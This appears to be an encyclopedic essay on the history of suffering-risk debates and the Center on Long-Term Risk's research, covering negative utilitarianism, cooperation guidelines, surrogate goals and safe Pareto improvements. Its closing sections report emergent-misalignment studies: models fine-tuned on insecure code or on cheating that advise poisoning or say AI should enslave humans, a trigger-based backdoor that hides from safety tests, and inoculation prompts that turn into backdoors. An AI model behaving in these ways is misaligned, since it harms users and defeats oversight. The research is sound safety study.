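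Christiano accepted that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone committed to a suffering-focused view. In his view, such a person should prefer that the average civilization not exist. They also could not assume that humanity would be better than average because it hates suffering, since he believed that civilizations that hate suffering cause "almost all s-risks". Dai found it just as plausible that these civilizations reduce suffering overall.

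Christiano's guess was closer to Dai's position than this exchange suggests. In his first comment, he had guessed that mature civilizations that hate suffering reduce s-risks on balance. He thought immature civilizations probably provide much of the incentive for threats and have little power to prevent suffering, while sane and mature ones would add little to that incentive. If that is right, even someone who cares only about suffering has a reason to help humanity mature. He added that he had not thought about it much.

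Dai's plan also requires whoever controls the future to keep looking for the right answer and to care about it. Gloor worried that an AI might start with slightly wrong assumptions about probability or decision theory and never correct them, though he thought it might be able to repair itself. At the conference, someone had asked Daniel what to do if nobody solves moral philosophy before superintelligence arrives. Daniel thought it fairly likely that people would never agree on the details. Dai's plan requires the first superintelligence to leave the question open, though it doesn't require everyone to agree by then. Tomasik had long doubted that whoever gained that much power would leave it open.

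### Was any of this new?

The user komponisto had assumed that s-risks were "part of conventional wisdom on here all along" and was puzzled by the excitement. komponisto compared it to the way some people had treated *Superintelligence* as the origin of worries about AI, when Bostrom was summarizing years of discussion. Sotala disagreed. He recalled that people on LessWrong expected a failed AI to kill everyone or, less often, to create a future that was happy but went against human values.

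komponisto replied that MIRI's research included decision theory, which covers terrible outcomes as well as good ones. Another user, AlexMennen, objected that decision theory is about preferences in general. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the mathematics is the same whether C is death or extreme suffering, as long as the gaps between the outcomes are in the same proportions. Nobody could learn from the theory alone that astronomical suffering was a realistic danger.

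Komponisto had plenty of earlier writing to point to. One commenter cited Tomasik's 2011 post on Felicifia, and another mentioned Iain Banks's 2010 novel *Surface Detail*, about a war over virtual hells. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky's posts had covered the people an AI might simulate, and Dmytry's 2012 draft had covered AIs that were almost friendly. Years before the debate, a LessWrong user had also asked whether a future dominated by uploads might be worse than extinction, and learned that the argument went back at least to the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993.

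Most of this work was about particular dangers, and much of it was in comments, on other sites or under other names. It supports komponisto's claim that the idea was old, but not the claim that most users accepted it as a priority. Even cousin_it, who had discussed near misses in 2012, admitted having assumed that s-risks were too unlikely to worry about. casebash said many users, including casebash, had not really been aware of them. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk may have contributed to this.

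komponisto eventually conceded that one part might be new, the idea that preventing the worst outcomes could require different strategies from achieving good ones. Sotala said this was what he had taken to be one of the talk's main contributions. Althaus, Gloor and Tomasik had all made that argument before, but mostly outside LessWrong.

The debate did not make s-risks a regular topic on LessWrong. Ratios later asked in *Ratios's Shortform* why users barely discussed them, and whether people thought them too improbable or were afraid of the subject. Someone replied that the main reason was improbability, since an AI that would kill humans to use their atoms for something else would have no reason to keep suffering beings around either. This is a good reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would keep people alive in misery, but it does not rule out Daniel's example of a paperclip maximizer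 that creates new minds because they are useful to it.

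## How suffering-focused writers and their critics agreed to cooperate, and who objected

People who expect the future to be bad on balance have a reason to regret efforts to prevent human extinction, because those efforts make the bad future more likely. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, a 2025 article by Simon Knutsson, makes the general point that measures against one risk can increase another. But the people who feared s-risks and those who feared extinction read the same essays, worried about the same technology and often relied on the same donors. From about 2012, some of them looked for ways to work together.

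### Would a negative utilitarian destroy the world?

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain, and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. In 1958 R. N. Smart named this principle "negative utilitarianism" and argued that anyone who followed it would support destroying the world, because the destruction would cause far less suffering than everyday life would if it continued. Popper accepted that this would follow if minimizing suffering were the test of every right action. He said he had meant the principle only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

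Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), repeated Smart's objection for friends in the effective altruism movement, some of whom had surprised him by holding the view. He distinguished four versions of it and argued against each:

| Version | What it holds | Ord's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | It doesn't matter if a utopia loses almost all its joy, as long as nobody suffers |
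| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering | We should give up the joys of a utopia to spare one person a pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness outweighs suffering above some level | Somewhere between agony and a pinprick, a barely detectable difference has to matter infinitely |
| Weak | Suffering counts more than happiness, at some exchange rate | We should prevent trades that would make everyone better off |

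The threshold objection resembles the argument for choosing torture over dust specks, and people who prefer the specks can give the same replies. The last objection applies to Tomasik, who thought enormous amounts of happiness could make up for torture. Suppose suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, and someone accepts 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. The person is 5 units better off, but the moral total is 10 − 50 = −40, so the theory implies that they should be stopped. Ord called this absurd. Someone with Tomasik's view could reply that the trade does not make the person better off, because the units give suffering too little weight. The disagreement then depends on how to compare happiness and suffering, which Ord and Tomasik never settled.

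Knutsson (2016) complained that Ord made strong claims without enough caveats and did not refer readers to publications that challenged them. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers Ord's essay influential but has criticized its account of Popper's views.

Knutsson's more important reply, in the paper "The World Destruction Argument", is that classical utilitarians face a similar objection. If killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings would increase total happiness, a classical utilitarian would have to approve. In a later essay, Knutsson (2019) quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who in 1984 called this the "Replacement Argument", and notes that the classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the conclusion.

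This is a good reply to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism only because it could justify killing everyone, but it doesn't make negative utilitarianism any safer. The two theories also differ in practice, because a negative utilitarian wouldn't need a happier population to replace humanity, and nobody today has one. A civilization that could make hedonium would have a replacement, so the difference might not last.

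### Tomasik's case for compromise

Tomasik expected space colonization to increase suffering, but he advised people who agreed with him not to fight it. He argued that somebody would probably develop the technology anyway, that stopping everyone would require extreme measures, and that those who carried on would end up with most of the world's power. He thought suffering reducers had only a tiny chance of complete victory and were more likely to get a good part of what they wanted through compromise. They would accept colonization, and the colonizers would in return give more weight to preventing suffering, for example by not spreading wildlife or simulating suffering minds. Cooperation would also benefit suffering reducers if colonization turned out to reduce suffering anyway, which he thought had a roughly 30% chance of happening.

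He compared the two sides' choices about how to use their resources to a prisoner's dilemma, and suggested that they could cancel opposing donations and fund something they both wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has $1 million. If one side spends its money lobbying for or against colonization, it gains 4 points and the other side loses 4. If it spends the money on a shared project, such as making AI less likely to cause suffering, both sides gain 3.

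| | Suffering reducers share | Suffering reducers lobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonizers share | 6 each | Colonizers −1, reducers 7 |
| Colonizers lobby | Colonizers 7, reducers −1 | 0 each |

Each side does better by lobbying, whatever the other does, but each gets 0 if both lobby and 6 if both share. Repeating the choice can solve this problem. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies were "nice", meaning they never defected first. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers should not defect first either, but should be willing to retaliate temporarily if colonizers ignored their concerns. In the example, a side that lobbies once gains 1 extra point, but if the other side retaliates once, the first side gets −1 instead of 6 in the next round, a loss of 7. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance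 of another round is above one in seven.

The real groups are much less equal. If the colonizers have $10 million and everyone lobbies, the colonizers get 40 − 4 = 36 points and the reducers get −36. If everyone instead gives all their money to the shared project, each side gets 33, so the colonizers will refuse. But if each side moves only $1 million from lobbying to the shared project, lobbying still gives them 36 and −36, and both gain 6 points from the project. A small group can therefore make a deal that helps both sides, though the reducers still end up at −30 here.

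Tomasik's argument is weaker if one side might eventually stop needing the other. A group that controlled a superintelligence would have little reason to fear retaliation. Tomasik wanted compromises to be "robust bargaining arrangements", but did not explain how such an arrangement could bind a group that powerful.

Tomasik also worried about reputation. Nazi atrocities made eugenics more of a taboo, and critics of technology sometimes get compared to the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs. He did not want suffering reducers to become "a despised group" in the same way, especially since almost everyone cares about preventing suffering. In a forum discussion, *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, a commenter did accuse the Foundational Research Institute of promoting "mass-termination of human and non-human life", and said the Centre for Effective Altruism was promoting terrorism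 by endorsing the institute.

### Gloor on the incentive to reflect

Lukas Gloor had tried to suit both sides by keeping the 2016 essay on s-risks balanced. In the June 2017 debate on LessWrong, he pointed out that the two sides have different reasons to encourage moral reflection. People who give priority to suffering want others to think about their values now, at least enough to decide whether preventing s-risks should come first. People who think the badness of bad futures is unlikely to greatly exceed the goodness of good ones have a reason to urge caution about population ethics, which includes questions such as whether it is good to create happy people. They would rather leave firm conclusions until later. Gloor noted that this second approach is also better for cooperation, because everyone can work on safe AI that helps people reflect, whatever they expect to conclude.

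This is close to Wei Dai's plan of surviving first and answering the hard questions later. It is a bigger concession for suffering-focused people, though, because they have more to lose if humanity survives and the reflection never happens.

Another user in the debate, RomeoStevens, reported feeling "less likely to nuke the planet" when intelligent people took s-risks seriously, but was unsure whether to endorse that reaction. Someone replied that they supported this compromise and agreed not to destroy the world.

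Knutsson recalls that some years before 2019, Gloor and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill discussed a more specific proposal, that effective altruists treat suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. Knutsson did not know if they reached an agreement, and thought nobody should make such agreements in private. An agreement would have been a large concession by the suffering-focused side, because with that weighting, the future would be good on balance across almost all of Tomasik's range of estimates.

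### Two sets of guidelines

People working on s-risks and people working on existential risks collaborated little until 2018, according to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*. The foundation, which ran Gloor's institute, thought this lack of collaboration had kept others from taking more interest in its work. It asked others in effective altruism for feedback and decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead, a program officer at the large funder Open Philanthropy, on guidelines for how each side should write about the far future.

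Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, were mainly worried about people who held three beliefs at once:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always maximize expected value from one's own point of view, even against common-sense rules and the wishes of most other people.
- One should take one's beliefs literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

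Someone who held all three beliefs might try to cause extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. The foundation already argued against the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so it wanted suffering-focused writers to promote the first belief less.

The most questionable part of the plan is that it discourages discussion of whether the future is likely to be bad. That question matters greatly when deciding what to work on, and discussing it less makes it harder to answer. The guidelines recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall", though they do not forbid mentioning it. They advise authors who still want to address the larger question to include some of the best arguments against their own position, even beyond what academic norms require. They also encourage these authors to promote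 cooperation and to describe suffering graphically only where essential. If honesty and cooperation conflict, authors should "side with honesty". The recommendations cover everything from social media to scholarly publications.

Vollmer and colleagues argued that cooperating would also help to reduce suffering. They wrote that attempts to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and could increase suffering. Even a reputation for favoring extinction could exclude the foundation from work on AI alignment. Cooperation could bring joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors. They added that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. On this view, the best argument for working on s-risks depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people work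 on them.

Beckstead wrote the counterpart, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, for people who mainly wanted to prevent extinction and secure a good future. He asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to mention goals besides survival, such as preventing AI arms races. He also asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the View that the existence of many happy generations is very valuable. He recommended discussing ways to reduce astronomical harms where this seemed useful and the audience was receptive, and put that recommendation in bold because it was especially important to the foundation. He did not want anyone to treat an idea as more plausible than they thought it was.

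MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and two other organizations endorsed Beckstead's document, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman. Both sets of guidelines also reject severe violence for the sake of a good cause and say that people who commit or advocate it are not welcome in effective altruism.

### The grant

In July 2019, the month Beckstead's guidelines were last updated, Open Philanthropy recommended granting the foundation $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, this would cover about half of the foundation's $994,000 budget for 2020. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators.

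Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), says the funder had felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's earlier work. Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative work could be counterproductive without careful communication. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and others in the field to focus more on goals that people with different values share.

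The foundation wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The grant and the guidelines were connected at least in that both organizations wanted more careful communication and the foundation expected funders to respond to it. But neither organization said in its account that the foundation had to write or distribute guidelines to receive the grant.

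### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson, who had also criticized Shulman's comparison of pleasure and pain, was a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute and a PhD student at Stockholm University. On July 18, 2019, Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's executive directors, showed him both sets of guidelines and called them a "coordinated effort". Torges wrote that the foundation would do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks, but that other widely read texts would take its perspective into account more. It had already been able to comment on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Knutsson objected to the arrangement and asked the institute to remove him from its website.

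In October he published his criticism in *Problems in Effective Altruism and Existential Risk and What to Do About Them*. He argued that the money and the guidelines together discouraged people from expressing certain ethical views. Beckstead's dissertation had argued that a long future has great expected value. The foundation's guidelines discouraged people from promoting a more negative view, and suggested that they cite the dissertation and several works by Beckstead's colleagues.

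Some of the criticism is based on private conversations. Knutsson wrote that he was told he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He also gathered from a manager at the foundation that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them. He understood them to be binding on the foundation's employees and grantees. The September version of the guidelines presents its advice as encouragement and mentions no such obligation. Knutsson thought it might be milder than the July version he had first seen, which the foundation would not show him again.

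Knutsson also described two attempts to influence discussion of his own work. After a journal had accepted "The World Destruction Argument", Torges asked if he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue the matter. Jonas Vollmer, the other executive director, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from publishing a forum post that quoted the paper if the post had used a "world destruction" framing. The post appeared and Knutsson did not change the paper, so these cases do not show that anyone suppressed either. But the request to reword an academic paper came from the recipient of a large grant, soon after an agreement about how to discuss the paper's subject, so it was bound to look like pressure.

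Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole reason for the guidelines, since some of those involved had promoted forms of utilitarianism that could also justify killing. He suspected that Beckstead might have wanted his own moral views to spread in place of competing ones, but said he was not accusing anyone at the foundation or the institute of malicious intentions.

### The answers

Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. According to his summary in *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (Knutsson, 2019), it replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson put similar questions to Torges. He reports in *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019) that Torges first said he could not share further information, and later said the foundation was not interested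 in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. In these replies, neither organization confirmed or denied that the grant was conditional on the guidelines.

The foundation published both sets of guidelines that December. It admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner. It also acknowledged that some people in its network were dissatisfied with the result.

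In the comments on the announcement, a reader called the exchange "a bit asymmetric". Classical utilitarians already consider astronomical suffering bad, so they give up little by mentioning it, but the foundation was asking suffering-focused writers to present arguments against their own values. The foundation replied that the request in both documents was to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments while representing one's own views honestly. It also thought that balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism, and said that most of the feedback had been positive. The reader still saw a difference but accepted that the deal might be fair.

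Beckstead's request that writers state their assumptions about the value of future generations also applied to his own side. But he only asked them not to suggest that survival guarantees a nearly ideal future, so they could still say that the future would probably be good. The foundation's guidelines recommended that suffering-focused writers avoid saying that it could be bad overall. The reader's objection therefore seems right about this part of the agreement, even if the suffering-focused side gained more from it in influence and money than it gave up.

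The reader also asked whether the guidelines would discourage people from arguing that other work should take priority over preventing extinction, or from advocating voluntary extinction. The foundation replied briefly that the first seemed fine, but the second might inspire riskier content, depending on how people framed it.

The foundation had promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020 and change or drop them if necessary. By then it had moved its s-risk work to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which postponed the review by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

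## The Center on Long-Term Risk's research after 2017

In 2017 the Foundational Research Institute had few specific proposals for preventing s-risks. In the LessWrong debate that June, Christiano's best idea for direct action was to make civilization less vulnerable to extortion. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, and much of its research since then has been about threats and conflict between AI systems. More recently, it has also studied how language models come to behave maliciously.

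### Redirecting threats

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work there in 2016 proposed a way to make threats less harmful. Tobias Baumann wrote the first public post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals". Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea when he proposed using a decoy to protect an AI from sign flips.

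A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of anything important. In Baumann's example, from *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

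*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative ads unless a company leaves the local market. The company's owner has told the AI agent running the company to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the ads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market is worth $400 to either side and the ads would do $500 of damage. The agent gives in to 30% of threats, and the rival always carries out the threats the agent refuses.

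| | Rival threatens to run ads | Rival threatens to burn money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's expected loss | 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 500 = $470 | 0.3 × 400 = $120 |
| Rival's expected gain | 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 100 = $50 | 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 100 = $50 |

The rival does equally well either way, but the owner loses $350 less if the rival threatens to burn money. This works only if the agent takes the harmless threat seriously. If the agent always refused, the rival would go back to threatening ads.

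Since the rival gains the same from both threats, it might threaten ads anyway. The owner could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of ads. But then a rival that ignored the surrogate goal would face an agent that no longer responded to ordinary threats as the owner wanted.

Baumann listed other difficulties. Bob might threaten both murder and the sphere to put more pressure on Alice. Baumann suggested that she should mind larger spheres more, so that Bob could add pressure by threatening a bigger one instead. Alice also has to convince Bob that her goals have changed, although once they have, she would rather he didn't know about the sphere. The new threat should be about as attractive to Bob as the old one. If it is more attractive, he will make more threats, and if it is less attractive, he may punish Alice for adopting the goal. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing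 surrogate goals*, Baumann named private information as a key obstacle, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

Yudkowsky had objected that an AI would want to remove its decoy, or surrogate, goal. Baumann replied that the AI could commit itself to keeping the goal, though he admitted it was unclear how. Even a perfect surrogate goal would not stop extortionists from gaining resources or reduce the suffering that an AI causes as a by-product.

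### Why AI systems might fight

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) included surrogate goals in a much broader research agenda. Clifton wanted to prevent "cooperation failures" between powerful AI systems, such as destructive wars and threats that are carried out.

The agenda draws on an old question about why rational countries go to war. War is destructive, so two rational countries should both prefer a settlement that gives each side what it could expect to win by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why they might fight anyway. They may not trust each other to keep the agreement, they may have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

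Clifton used an example by another political scientist, Robert Powell, to argue that the third reason is weak. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two countries, one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting itself. The expected gain from fighting is 60 − 20 = 40 for the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 for the weaker one. If they instead let a trusted war simulator pick the winner with the same odds, their expected gains are 60 and 40. They would still have to agree on the odds, and the loser would have to accept the result. Anyone worried about s-risks would also want the simulator to be fairly crude, because Tomasik had warned that detailed simulations of battles might contain conscious soldiers.

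AI systems may be better than humans at making commitments that others can verify. This could help them keep agreements, but it could also make conflict worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Transparency doesn't clearly solve the problem. A country that watches its rival may notice a doomsday device in time to avoid building one too, but a country also has more reason to build such a device if its rival can see it.

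In the 2017 debate, one LessWrong user had expected a single superintelligence to defeat its rivals quickly, leaving little conflict to prevent. Clifton agreed that one dominant system seemed safer in this respect at first sight, but thought the question needed much more study.

The 2020 agenda still influences the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities, according to its *Research* page, which also lists a 2022 series by Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni on when technical work to reduce AI conflict would make a difference. They considered two reasons why very capable AIs might not avoid conflict on their own. The AIs might end up in a conflict that both sides consider costly, or they might not mind a conflict that humans would consider terrible.

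Other researchers were working on related problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, inspired the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The paper is about cooperation in general, from driving on highways to keeping the peace, and people can work on this subject without giving special priority to suffering.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed safe Pareto improvements as a more general and rigorous version of surrogate goals. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

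The word "safe" matters because it is often hard to predict what would happen without the change. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. If each expects to win, both may turn down an offer that would save them from a crash.

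In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how players can avoid this problem. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would normally never concede, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome totals more than 6, so the players can use the extra payoff to achieve an improvement.

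The two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and commit to what they will do after each result. If the first player wrote "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 in compensation. If both wrote "dare", they both dare with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average.

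| What the players choose | Original payoffs (first, second) | New payoffs (first, second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice as before and should play the same way, but no result is worse for either of them and most are better. They don't need to agree on who would have won.

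Sauerberg had introduced these paper games, called token games, with Oesterheld in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). In the later paper they generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments made safe improvements possible far more often than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since each would prefer the one that pays them more. The payoffs were random, so the experiment doesn't show how often real conflicts would allow such a deal.

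*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), is about games between computer programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' original strategies would lead to a bad outcome, they can renegotiate to reach a better one. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each will want to renegotiate, and none will end up worse off than if it had given the other everything it demanded. For example, if each driver loses 10 in a crash and a driver who swerves alone loses 1, players who would have crashed lose at most 1 each. Renegotiation can't guarantee them a smaller loss.

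### Would AI systems use them?

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, two AIs might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either learns what the other has done. Developers might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The AI would have to decide for itself when the exception applied, so developers who didn't fully trust its judgment would have good reason to hesitate.

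An AI might also refuse a safe improvement because of how others would respond. A party that expects a less destructive simulated war instead of a real one may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore wants parties to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Researchers have not settled exactly what this should mean. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival participates, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse.

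Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran the first experiments on giving surrogate goals to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. They tried four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do.
- They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the right responses.
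- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the new version without seeing the original.
- They used the same three steps but fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

The fine-tuning and three-step methods worked much better than the simple prompt, and the three-step method had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' responses by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, and the researchers got usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

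Oesterheld and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the refusals may no longer be a problem. A more basic limit is that the models could only give in to a threat or reject it, and nobody in the experiment had to choose which threat to make. The experiment showed that a model can respond to two threats in nearly the same way, but not that a real extortionist would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

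### Malevolent people

Gloor had worried in 2016 about psychopaths ruling galaxies. David Althaus and Baumann made such people their main subject in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They pointed out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had helped cause some of the worst catastrophes in history. A similar ruler with advanced AI could do far more damage and might be impossible to remove.

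These traits tend to occur together, which some psychologists attribute to a shared "dark core" of personality. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* adds that people who score highly on this core seem more likely than average to reach powerful positions in government and business. If so, dangerous people are more common among leaders than in the general population.

Althaus and Baumann recommended developing tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, which institutions could use to screen candidates for powerful positions. Such tests would need to be very accurate. If 10 out of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, a test that identifies nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 59 people, only nine of them dangerous. A party or company could easily use the roughly 50 false positives to get rid of rivals. A malevolent leader who already had power could also abolish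 the test.

One advantage of this work over research on surrogate goals is that it can be worthwhile even if s-risks never happen, because malevolent rulers have existed and almost everyone wants fewer of them. The center's later research on AI models concerns some of the same traits. In 2023 Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote about how to make AIs less likely to be spiteful, meaning willing to accept a loss to harm someone else. A spiteful AI might not mind a destructive conflict, and surrogate goals would not deter it from causing real suffering.

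### Malicious personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a change in the center's experimental work, which had concentrated on measuring traits that could lead AIs to cause suffering in a conflict. The center now mainly tries to understand how such traits emerge and how to prevent them, and it also considers AIs that might want to cause suffering for other reasons. A "persona" here is a bundle of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behavior.

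The main reason to think in terms of personas is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues, including Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk, reported it in a 2025 paper that the center lists among its research. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. A 2026 follow-up in *Nature* reported misaligned responses in up to 50% of cases.

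Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class. This suggests that the misaligned models were learning something about the character of whoever would secretly write bad code. In another test, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model seemed normal unless the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test could have missed the problem.

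Anders Cairns Woodruff later found that the training examples don't have to be harmful. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste, such as liking music or architecture that most people dislike. On the questions from the original study, the model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. Further tests indicated that the unpopularity of the preferences caused this. In a similar experiment, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of models cheating on harmless tasks like writing poems. The model then wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

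These results make one kind of s-risk easier to imagine, because a model became malicious without anyone intending it or making a sign error in the code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both s-risks and existential risks. But a chatbot that recommends poison in one answer out of six doesn't necessarily have a lasting wish to make anyone suffer. Many of its other answers are normal, and it may just be imitating a villain. The experiments would be much stronger evidence about s-risks if they showed that such a persona could survive further training and pursue cruelty as a goal over long periods.

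### The limits of inoculation

The center's researchers helped develop inoculation prompting, which aims to prevent bad traits from spreading by asking the model for them during training. In a simple test, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on examples that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, but wanted it to learn only the capitals. They added an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples and removed it after training. The model then answered in English, in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

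Maxime Riché and Warncke found a problem with some of these results. If every training example has the same instruction, the model may learn to show its new traits only when it sees that instruction. Without the instruction, the bad trait seems to be gone, but the good trait is weaker too. Varying the instruction's wording across examples brought back the good trait, but also some of the bad one.

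The instruction can also become a backdoor, because similar prompts may bring out the bad trait after training. In 2026 Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by pairing ordinary prompts with examples they were confident were safe. These examples needed to be only 5% of the data, as long as they were repeated enough to make up a quarter of the training. Another group replaced the instruction with a removable add-on to the model. This worked in some cases where no prompt could produce the bad trait, but versions that kept more of the good traits usually suppressed the bad ones less well.

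All of these methods require developers to know which trait they want to suppress, or at least which examples are safe. A developer who doesn't know that training a model to admire ugly buildings can make it malicious won't think to inoculate against that.

### Present priorities and neglected concerns

The center says its current work concerns harmful tendencies in AI systems, such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and failures of cooperation between these systems. The agendas on personas and safe Pareto improvements cover most of this work. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so the center wanted to build expertise that these groups would value. This helps explain the move toward experiments on language models.

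The Center on Long-Term Risk is still a small organization. Its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* reports that Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and that Taylor, who took over research, left in August. The center wanted to raise $400,000 for 2026 and hire one to three more experimental researchers. Its former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, stopped operating in 2025, and the center is now an independent charity based in London.

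The center has given much less attention to several of the early worries. Few of the research outputs it lists from 2020 onward are about suffering subroutines, wild animals in space or tests for conscious simulations. Gloor's proposals for backup and dummy goals have not become a research program either. Researchers elsewhere have taken up some of these worries in work on AI consciousness, but mostly to decide how people should treat AI systems, not to estimate how much suffering a superintelligence might cause inside its own computations.

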